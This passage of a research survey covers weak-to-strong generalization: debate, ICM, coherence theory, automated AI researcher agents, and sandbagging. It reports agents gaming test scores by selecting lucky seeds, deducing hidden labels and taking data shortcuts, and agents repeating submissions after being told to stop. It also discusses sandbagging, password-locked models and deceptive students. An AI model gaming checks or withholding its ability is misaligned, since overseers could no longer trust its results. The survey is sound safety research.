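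The auxiliary models may know more than the supervisor, so better labels would not prove that the debate helped. The experimenter should also train a student on labels that an auxiliary model produces alone. If that student does equally well, the supervisor and the debate did not improve the result.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that weaker judges benefit more from a longer debate. It studies reinforcement learning in which a judge model's verdicts supply the rewards for training another model. It weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. It then compared an answer alone, an answer with an opponent's reply, and the same exchange with another turn for the first debater.

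The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate most reliably with three turns of debate, less reliably with two, and least reliably when it saw only the answer. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With the standard judge, preliminary experiments showed no benefit from the third turn. Debate did not make up for the judge's weakness, since two turns were much less robust with the weakened judge than with the standard one. The judgements were used as rewards during training, not as a fixed set of labels, so the result only indirectly supports using debate to produce weak labels.

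#### Combining supervisors

Several weak supervisors can correct one another if their mistakes differ. On a yes-or-no task, if three supervisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Written answers rarely match word for word, so *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines the supervisors token by token to generate a single answer.

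Another way to filter weak labels is to keep only those on which supervisors agree. If two independent supervisors are each 70% accurate on a yes-or-no task, this would keep 58% of the examples, and about 84% of the kept labels would be right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used such a filter as a baseline on their general-knowledge questions. Compared with random weak labels, it raised the OLMo2-13B student's accuracy from 74.7% to 76.7% but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 86.0% to 85.1%. One possible reason for the drop is that the supervisors made similar mistakes, so agreement mostly selected easy questions.

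A much stronger model can improve the selection further. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a 72B reward model to choose mathematics solutions, a 4B student scored 23.3%, compared with 22.0% with the trust function and 22.9% with ground truth. But the reward model is far more capable than the student, so this experiment no longer tests weak supervision.

### Labels from the strong model itself

Unsupervised elicitation trains a model on labels it generates itself, chosen for their mutual consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the pretrained model can predict from one another and that follow simple logical rules. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than B, B is not better than A.

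Each complete set of labels gets the score

U = αP − I.

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees all the other labelled examples. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, P is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42, compared with −2.77 if each probability is 0.5. Labels that follow one concept the model recognizes should therefore score higher than arbitrary ones.

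The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to those already labelled. The search can return to an earlier example, which lets it correct mistakes.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and choose the label that the model finds most likely.
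4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Accept the change if U rises. Otherwise, accept it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a temperature that falls over time.
6. When the search ends, fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score, which helps it escape a poor early choice. With the paper's settings, it accepts a change that lowers U by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% at the thousandth.

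Step 4 is necessary because maximizing the score alone leaves many contradictions in place. Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50, so the two sets of four labels above differ by about 118 points, while a contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two.

#### Comparison with correct and crowdsourced labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, judging answers in TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and choosing the better of two responses in the Alpaca dataset. They used Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and the 70B version for the other two. A fourth task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, tested an ability that models already have and people largely lack. The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned models in percent.

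| Task | Correct labels | Crowdsourced labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca responses | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of the accuracy achieved with correct labels on three tasks, and did better than crowdsourced labels on Alpaca. The untrained models had scored about 48% to 60% on those three tasks, so the search brought out an ability that a plain prompt had not. The Alpaca comparison somewhat favours ICM, because each crowdsourced training label came from one person while the test labels were majority votes of four.

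On the gender task, five annotators averaged about 60% accuracy on the test pairs and 53.8% on the 48 training pairs. Prompting the model with their labels for the training pairs did much worse than ICM. Because these labels were so few and barely better than guessing, the result is weak evidence about how well plain fine-tuning would do with a large set of human judgements.

The source of the model's mistakes matters here too. ICM's labels produced better results than correct labels with random errors added to match ICM's accuracy, although students had resisted random errors most easily in earlier experiments. This is possibly because ICM's mistakes fall on examples the model would get wrong anyway, so they do little harm. The comparison also used prompting, which gives a model less opportunity than fine-tuning to average out random errors.

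The search was fairly robust to wrong initial labels. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, performance dropped only moderately when all of them were wrong. Without the logical rules, the search almost always ended up giving every Alpaca comparison the same label, a labeling that is easy to predict but useless. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

#### A reward model for Claude

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. For each of 5,000 pairs of responses, the task was to judge which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The examples were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers changed the search. They divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, used it to relabel the part left out, and repeated this for each part. Where labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was most confident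 about and changed the rest to match.

They then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model trained on production-quality human labels. A separate Claude 4 Opus reward model scored the assistants' responses. The two did equally well on average, but the assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

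ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of response comparisons. The unsupervised Sonnet model averaged 79% accuracy, below the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most reward models did little better than guessing, while the human-supervised Sonnet model reached 66%. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did beat training on only 512 human labels, by 6% with Sonnet and 15.2% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, so ICM is most useful when good human labels are scarce.

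#### When consistency finds another concept

Labels can be perfectly consistent and still describe the wrong task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the instruction or the unlabelled poems indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

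Farquhar and colleagues (2023) raised a similar objection to earlier unsupervised methods, which looked for features that satisfied logical rules. Many prominent features satisfy such rules but are unrelated to truth. On the three main tasks, ICM beat one of these methods, CCS, by 10 to 28 points. Mutual predictability excludes features that do not form a pattern the model recognizes, but it does not distinguish between two patterns that are both easy to predict. One such pattern is what most people would believe, which is the answer the human simulator described earlier would give. ICM's high score on TruthfulQA is some evidence that its labels followed truth rather than common belief, at least where the model had learned the correct answer.

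### A theory of coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why methods such as ICM work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the log of its joint probability under a model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the set. A more coherent set has a shorter description when the model is used to compress it.

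The theory assumes that a model has N correct labels and many unlabelled questions. It considers methods that choose the set of answers with the highest value of

accuracy on the labels − √[(2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where b is the length of the set's description in bits and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a set that takes 50 bits to describe has a penalty of 7 percentage points, and one that takes 500 bits has a penalty of 22 points. The penalty discourages answers that fit the known labels only by treating every question as a special case.

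Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from describing the answers with the model closest to the process that generates the correct ones, and they argue that in practice this is a pretrained language model. The theory therefore predicts success when the correct answers are likely under the pretrained model. It fits the poem experiment, since a preference for the word "sun" is an unlikely meaning of "better".

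However, the guarantee depends on correct labels. With N = 100, the penalty for a 50-bit description is 73 points, which leaves almost no guarantee, and with no labels the formula does not apply. For purely unsupervised methods such as ICM, the researchers offer only a conjecture about when these methods reach the same solution. In their preliminary experiments, coherence was a better guide to truthfulness than a language model's judgements, but they did not compare coherence directly with other penalties.

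ICM also optimizes a slightly different quantity from coherence, because it predicts each label from all the others. Labels that support one another can therefore score well even if the model gives the whole set a low probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that for two labels the model gives "true, true" a probability of 0.88, "false, false" 0.10 and each mixed pair 0.01. Coherence favours "true, true" over "false, false" by a factor of 8.8. But if one label is "false", the other is also "false" with a probability of 0.91, so ICM's measure favours "true, true" by a factor of only about 1.2.

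### When the supervisor adds information

If a strong model already represents the intended concept, its supervisor may only need to indicate which concept is meant. On the gender task, ICM reached almost 80% accuracy using only a description and one logical rule. More human judgements of the same quality would have added little information that the model lacked, and a student that learned their pattern of mistakes would have become less accurate.

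The poem task needs information from outside the model, because only the supervisor knows about the preference for poems about the sun. A few labels may be enough to single out one rule, but they have to include pairs on which the plausible rules disagree. If the poem about the sun is also better written, preferring it does not show which quality the supervisor wants.

The Claude reward models are a less clear case. Human labels helped on the difficult comparisons, either because they added information the model lacked or because ICM failed to elicit information it already had. More capable pretrained models may need human labels less. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of correct labels with Llama 8B but roughly matched them with Llama 70B.

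An experimenter can test what weak labels contribute by training three copies of the strong model on a practice task, one on labels it generated itself with ICM, one on weak labels and one on ground truth. If the ICM student matches the ground-truth student, the strong model did not need the information in the weak labels. If the weak-label student beats the ICM student, the supervisor contributed something that optimizing for consistency did not, even if only which concept to use.

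In practice, there is no ground-truth student for comparison, so Wen and colleagues expect people to keep specifying what they want and checking that the model has interpreted it as intended. The most useful cases to check are those where the intended concept and a likely substitute give different answers, such as a widely believed false claim. A few dozen reliable judgements on such cases could show that the model has learned the wrong concept when thousands of ordinary labels would not.

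## Automated research on weak-to-strong training

Researchers chose and tuned the methods in the last two sections largely by hand. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents did this work. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code, read the results and keep working for hours without help. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods on this problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

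There are several reasons to be cautious about this figure, and the researchers give most of them themselves.

### Three tasks and a scoring server

Each of the three tasks is a choice between two answers. Each has an ordinary test set and an out-of-distribution test set that comes from another source or contains harder problems.

| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
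|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chat responses | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a mathematics solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Judge whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The researchers tried to remove shortcuts from the data. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty alone. The agents did not have the correct labels but could send predictions to a remote server for a PGR score as often as they liked.

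The two researchers tuned four baseline methods from earlier papers: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Most had a PGR of around 0.2.

The agents searched for methods only on the chat task. They kept finding ways to score well on mathematics and coding without using the weak labels or the strong model's abilities, so the researchers used those two tasks only to test finished methods.

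### Comparing the agents with the researchers

Each of the nine agents had its own environment, but they all posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction. One was to use tools for examining a model's internals, and another was to reweight the training data, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

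The starting directions seem to have helped a lot. A second team of nine agents without them soon focused on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model trains on its own labels. Anthropic puts that team's final PGR at almost triple the human baseline, or somewhat below 0.69. Some of the difference between the teams may be luck, since there was only one team of each kind.

More detailed guidance made the agents worse in development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps took untested ideas straight into full training, while agents without one tended to run a small experiment first. Giving the agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked poorly.

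The comparison with people is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They also limited themselves to four existing methods, whereas the agents started with working code for those methods and could invent others. *Takes on automating alignment*, a forum post about the study, argues that people could have outperformed the agents with the same number of experiments, but nobody has tested this. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than researchers.

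### What the agents discovered

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail, and list none of them at 0.97.

| Method | PGR on the chat task | Signal used besides the weak labels themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | 0.93 | Whether the strong model's preferences reverse when the two responses swap places |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | The strong model's own preferences before fine-tuning |
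| Overlap density | 0.75 | Which examples the strong model represents as similar |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | The supervisor's confidence in each label |
| Learnability weighting | 0.62 | How much the student's loss on each example falls during training |

The curriculum trains the student for two epochs on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. One of the human baselines also trained on confident labels, but none of the four earlier methods scored above 0.23. The second stage may explain the difference, but so may the many smaller choices that the agents could adjust using a score as feedback.

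#### Posterior labels

This method estimates how far to trust each weak label and replaces the label with a corrected one. It gets the correction by asking the strong model the same question before any fine-tuning.

1. Ask the strong model which response is better, using several prompt wordings and showing the responses in both orders. Three wordings give six answers. For each, record the margin log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive if the model favours response A.
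2. For each example, note the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margin varies between prompts, and whether the two models prefer the same response.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and how often it chooses A when B is better. The estimate needs no correct labels. It picks the error rates that make the supervisor's actual choices most likely, given the strong model's answers.
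4. Combine the strong model's answer with the supervisor's choice to get a new soft label.
5. Fine-tune the student on the new labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and calculate the labels again. The method does this twice.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Let q be the strong model's probability that A is better, t the rate at which the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and f the rate at which it chooses A when B is better. If the supervisor chose A, the new label is

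qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

Suppose q is 0.3, t is 0.8 and f is 0.4. The new label is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46, so it leans slightly towards B although the supervisor chose A. If the supervisor is more reliable on examples like this one, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the label is 0.79, which agrees with the supervisor's choice. If t and f are equal, the choice carries no information and the label is q.

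The confidence loss described earlier also mixes the weak label with the student's answer, but it gives the weak label the same weight on every example, while here the weight depends on how reliable the supervisor seems to be on that kind of example. Neither method can correct a mistake that both models make. For example, if B is better but the strong model gives A a probability of 0.7, the first pair of error rates produces a label of 0.82 for A, and training makes the strong model more confident in the wrong answer.

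#### The consistency probe

This method finds a direction in the strong model's internal features that might represent response quality. It uses the fact that changing the order of two responses doesn't change which one is better.

1. Show the strong model each pair of responses in both orders. At each layer, train a probe without labels so that its preference reverses when the order does, and keep the probe from the layer with the lowest loss. This is a version of CCS, one of the unsupervised methods that ICM outperformed.
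2. The probe divides responses into two groups without indicating which group is better. Choose the interpretation that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
3. Resample the training data. Where the probe and the supervisor agree, weight the example by whichever of them is more confident. Where they disagree, give it almost no weight.
4. Fine-tune the student for one pass on the resampled data, with the supervisor's soft labels and both orders of each pair.
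5. Make small random changes to the student's weights and move towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent. This step uses 200 random training examples and no labels.
6. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds and average the resulting students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

For step 5, let p₁ be the student's probability that the response shown first is better, and p₂ the same probability after the responses swap places. The score for the pair is

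(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|.

A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 prefers the same response both times and scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 both times prefers whichever response comes first and scores 0.16. But a student that consistently prefers the worse response, giving 0.1 and then 0.9, also scores 0.8. The weak labels therefore have to lead the student to favor the better response before step 5 begins.

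They may not have to do much more than that. Step 2 uses all the weak labels together to make a single yes-or-no decision, which the supervisor could get right with a small sample. Running the method with only a hundred weak labels would show how much the rest contribute. If the PGR barely fell, the supervisor's main role would be to identify the concept, as in the poem example.

The PGR of 0.93 is probably too high unless the ceiling model also used both orders and an average over 16 seeds.

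#### Overlap density

Wen and colleagues give overlap density as an example of an "alien" idea that people might not have considered. This method scores each weak label by whether a probe on the strong model's features can predict it, whether the example's neighbours share it, how many close neighbours the example has, and whether the supervisor was moderately uncertain. The student then trains on the best-scoring half.

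EleutherAI had built filters from the first two of these signals, but the filters did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Overlap density discards half of the data instead of a tenth and adds two more signals. Either change could explain the better result. Overlap density was also found through a long search guided by test scores, so a favourable choice of settings could explain part of the improvement.

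### Unlimited scoring and gamed results

Because the server scored every submission on the test questions, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was essentially a validation set. Suppose an agent trains 100 equally good students and each score has an independent random error of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds 0.25 to the PGR. (These numbers are invented, and the real effect would be smaller if all the students tended to fail on the same questions.)

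In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents spaced out their submissions and used the same tricks.

Other tricks bypassed the weak-to-strong problem. In mathematics, the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so an agent could judge solutions without using the supervisor. In coding, agents grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests for the programs and ran them. Some of these methods would be sensible ways to check work in practice, but a high score from them does not measure how well a model learns from weak labels.

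Agents also deduced the correct labels of a few test questions from changes in the server's scores between submissions. This was cheating, and it could in principle raise the PGR to 1. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so the known cases should not affect the 0.97 figure, though others may have gone unnoticed. Repeated selection on the test set is harder to disqualify because it is a matter of degree.

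In mathematics and coding, the out-of-distribution tests did not expose methods that used patterns in the data as shortcuts. The same patterns held in the out-of-distribution questions, so these methods scored well on them too.

### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

To check whether the discoveries were specific to the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding. They could tune settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove any part of a method. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding figure is about twice that of the best human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding.

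This is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement, since lucky seeds or labels extracted from the chat task could not produce a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics problems. The figures may still be somewhat high if test scores guided the tuning. The transfer tests also used the same models throughout, so they do not show whether the methods work with a different supervisor or student.

Wen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the second method failed because it relies heavily on the strong model's answers before fine-tuning, which were much weaker in coding than in mathematics. In the posterior-label formula, for instance, an unreliable q would often replace a correct weak label with a wrong one.

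They also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful chat responses. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method this trial tested. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the best method's gains disappeared in production. But the full study says the trial tested the posterior-label method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. The methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97 apparently had no such trial.

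The researchers attribute this to the base model's preferences on the production data, which were too weak to correct the labels. If q is close to 0.5 on every example, it adds almost no information to the supervisor's labels. With t at 0.8 and f at 0.4, a q of 0.5 gives a new label of 0.67, which still favours the supervisor's choice. The student would then train on much the same labels as before.

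They suspect the problem was how they asked for the preferences. They had the model choose between A and B in a single token, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations. One unsuccessful trial of one method isn't enough to tell whether the approach works at this scale. Anyone considering the method could first run a quick check on a practice task with known answers, to measure whether the untrained strong model's preferences are accurate enough to correct the supervisor's.

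### Responses and later work

The code and datasets are public, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The closest outside evidence is *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, in which Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes three runs on other tasks. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours.

In one run, an agent decided that the hidden test score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky result. The researcher in charge knew the task well but missed this and judged the run a success. In another run, language models judged the agents' writing and gave the same text scores of 5.75 and 3.0. The agents responded by repeatedly submitting identical text, and did so again after the researchers told them to try something new. The same behaviour appeared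 when the team repeated this run with a different Claude model.

The selection of lucky seeds in the weak-to-strong study was therefore probably not peculiar to its server. In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the score reached its maximum almost immediately, and the agents then designed harder tests of their own. With only three tasks, this observation is suggestive at best.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people defined the measure in this study, PGR, and the agents only optimized it. Much of alignment research has no measure this clear and requires judgements that people get wrong in consistent ways. Agents trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues do not dispute the PGR of 0.97, but their argument limits what one can infer from it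 about research that nobody can score automatically.

An August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. It added several safeguards, including a benchmark hidden from the agents and a monitor that read their code before each training run, but still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Repeating the weak-to-strong search with these safeguards, and scoring the winning method once on questions the server had never used, would show how much of the 0.97 remains.

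## Judging whether the results apply to people supervising superhuman models

Even if the agents' PGR of 0.97 held up under every check, it would still come from one small model supervising a somewhat larger one. How well it applies to people supervising superhuman models depends on how much the two situations differ. Burns and colleagues emphasize two differences, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage, and think both could make current results look too good.

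### How well a student can imitate people

Imitation saliency is how easily a student can represent what its supervisor would say. Pretraining gives a model practice at predicting people but not small models. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the weak labels will generalize worse under plain fine-tuning.

In EleutherAI's Bayesian reading, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because the rules of thumb also account for the supervisor's mistakes. The student can still end up closer to the truth if pretraining has given the truth a higher prior probability than the rules of thumb.

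A rough calculation shows how large that head start has to be. Suppose a supervisor gives 10,000 yes-or-no labels and 30% of them are wrong. A student that knows the truth and treats the mistakes as random needs about 0.88 bits to encode each label, or 8,800 bits in all, while one that knows the supervisor's pattern exactly needs none. An ideal learner would therefore imitate the supervisor unless the supervisor's pattern took at least 8,800 bits more to specify than the truth did.

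Describing the quirks of a small neural network might well take that many bits. But a superhuman model may already represent "what a typical person would say" as a single concept, and picking out that concept would take only the 20 or so bits calculated earlier. Even a hundred labels from a human supervisor could then favour imitation, since it would save 88 bits. Fine-tuning is not ideal inference, so these figures only illustrate the worry.

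Experiments so far cover the two extremes of how easily a student can imitate its supervisor. Larger students copied their small supervisors less, while writing the supervisor's verdict into the prompt removed nearly all of the student's gain over the supervisor. Human supervision probably falls between these extremes. Researchers could test the middle by pretraining the student further on the weak supervisor's answers to unrelated questions, then running the usual experiment. If PGR fell steadily as the student became more familiar with its supervisor, the current results would be a poor guide to human supervision.

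### Abilities that nobody has written down

Pretraining leakage means that the student's pretraining data already contained human demonstrations of the task, which was probably true for many of the language datasets. The student had in effect received good supervision before the experiment began. Superhuman knowledge might instead come from self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning and not appear in any human writing, which could make it harder to elicit.

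The image experiment partly addresses this concern by showing that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without this kind of leakage. However, any good representation of images probably separates dogs from bicycles, and we have less reason to expect a good representation of code to neatly separate safe code from dangerous code.

The problem may also be narrower than it appears. The new proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 were not in any textbook, but people have written a great deal about what makes a proof correct. To elicit a judgement of correctness, a supervisor needs the model to have that concept and apply it to unfamiliar work. Leakage of the concept would then occur in the real problem too, and the experiment would lack only the difficulty of the new cases.

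Burns and colleagues expect leakage to help prompting most, because a few-shot prompt encourages the model to predict some kind of human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output what it has learned, however it learned it. If they are right, methods that depend on a strong model's prompted answers, such as ICM and the posterior-label method, need particular caution.

A more direct test would use an ability that a model acquired through reinforcement learning and that no person has, such as a game-playing program's ability to judge positions that people cannot analyse. Much longer computation could supply the ground truth. The test would then show whether a weak player's labels can elicit an ability that the pretraining text could not have contained.

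### People as weak supervisors

OpenAI's reward-model experiment used human preferences as the ground truth and a small model as the weak supervisor, so it could not show whether a student can outperform people. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and checking whether the results look broadly similar.

Human labels raise problems that a small model's labels may not. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* estimates how reliable a label is by querying the weak supervisor several times. It acknowledges that these estimates do not address problems that could arise from people's subjectivity, variability, biases and differences in expertise. A person with a firm misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Asking people repeatedly also costs far more than rerunning a small model.

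People also have advantages over a GPT-2-level supervisor, because they can look things up, take longer over a hard case, or decline to answer. The same paper argues that human labels are unlikely to be entirely meaningless, so there might be fewer meaningless labels when its method is used in practice than in experiments.

To separate the effect of human mistakes from that of accuracy, researchers could ask non-experts to label questions with known answers, and choose a small model that labels the same questions equally accurately. They would then train one copy of the strong model on each set of labels. A lower PGR with the human labels would show that human mistakes reduce the strong model's performance more than the small model's mistakes do.

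Supervisors may also have learned from problems unlike the ones they must judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes using several weak models and adjusting how much the student relies on each during training, to favor those that best suit the new data. This seems promising when human experts have different backgrounds, but it can't correct a blind spot that all of them share.

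The students also differ from future systems. Lang and colleagues point out that their strong and weak models differ only in size, whereas future strong models may also reason and plan differently. A supervisor might then understand neither the model's answer nor how the model reached it.

### A student that withholds its ability

Everything so far assumes that the student is not trying to hide what it can do. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, could repeat its supervisor's answers even when it could give better ones. Training on weak labels would not discourage this, because the student gets its lowest loss by agreeing with the supervisor. The resulting PGR of zero would look the same as a genuine failure to generalize.

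Burns and colleagues exclude deceptive models by assumption. They expect base models to be highly intelligent but to have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to appear aligned during training while pursuing something else. They aim to elicit knowledge from such a model and use that knowledge to build an aligned system. This assumption is in tension with their account of leakage, in which superhuman abilities may come from reinforcement learning. It is less clear that a model trained that way to pursue goals over many steps would have no long-term goals of its own.

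#### Experiments with password-locked models

Researchers can study hidden abilities by deliberately training a model to hide them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the models used their full ability, so the researchers knew the most they could hope to recover. They then tried to recover that ability by training the models further without the password.

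On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others too.

Demonstrations from a weak supervisor, Llama 7B, were less effective. The locked models trained on them did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute the gain to weak-to-strong generalization. They add that the shortfall weakens the conclusions of safety evaluations like one reported in 2024, in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

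They also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations, rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and critiquing code, as long as the locked model's ordinary answers included some successes. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak model, so it rarely produced a good answer to reward. The rewards came from ground truth, so the result does not show that a weak supervisor's ratings would work.

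A locked model is also a simple imitation of the real danger, since it follows a fixed rule, has no goal, and does not try to resist retraining. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that its hidden ability may be unusually salient because they trained the model to perform the task well. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover the ability as models locked by fine-tuning, though recovery still succeeded. They conclude that fine-tuning effectively elicits the hidden abilities of current models but may be unreliable when a model's abilities exceed what human demonstrators can show.

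#### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Another approach is to detect the withholding instead of training it away. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) add increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights and measure its performance at each level. An ordinary model gets worse in a predictable way, while a sandbagging model responds anomalously. An anomaly would give an evaluator reason to distrust a low score, but its absence would not prove that the model was trying its best.

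Methods that rely on the strong model's own judgement are especially vulnerable to deception. Lang and colleagues use a classifier to decide whether the strong model knows an answer or needs the weak label. They concede that it might not be robust against a model that deceives its weak supervisor.

In the Alignment Forum post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a researcher named Ansh proposes testing every technique twice. The first test measures performance against withheld correct answers, much as existing experiments do, on the assumption that no model is trying to undermine its supervisors. In the second, one team prepares copies of the strong model that try to defeat the technique, and another team has to show that the technique still works on them.

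Ansh thinks the second test may be too severe for many weak-to-strong methods. Some of them read the model's internal features, so the first team has to be able to alter those features. A real scheming model probably could not alter its own features as freely. Still, Ansh does not know how anyone could become confident that the methods work on such a model.

### Checking success without ground truth

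Researchers cannot compute PGR on questions whose answers nobody knows, and a good average on past tasks does not prove that a particular student has generalized correctly. EleutherAI's results varied so much between tasks that it wants a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

Such a set can be fairly small if the only question is whether the student has improved on its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, the two can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 16% of examples, and a slow but trusted procedure checks 100 of those disagreements, chosen at random. If the student is right on 69 of them, it is about six points more accurate overall. The 95% range for the share of disagreements it gets right is about 60% to 78%, which is above 50% and therefore enough to show an improvement. Checking only disagreements doesn't identify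 mistakes that both models make or measure how far the student is from its ceiling.

The sample must represent the cases that matter, which is the hard part. If experts can check only the simpler disagreements, they learn nothing about the harder ones. In the blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI paper's authors, expects very expensive evaluations to remain possible in some rare cases. In all other cases, relying on the student means taking a "leap of faith on generalization". Leike adds that a superhuman model should be able to tell when its supervisors are doing this, so it would be a natural moment for the model to turn on them.

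#### Using fields where people can check

Ansh suggests testing models in fields that are as difficult as alignment research but easier to check, perhaps including the design of secure cryptography. People may be better at judging cryptographic work than alignment research because they have spent more effort on the field, not because its problems are easier. Developers could train a model with strong supervision in such a field and hope that what it learns carries over to alignment research. They could also withhold some of the correct answers and test weak-to-strong methods on the models they plan to deploy, so they wouldn't have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

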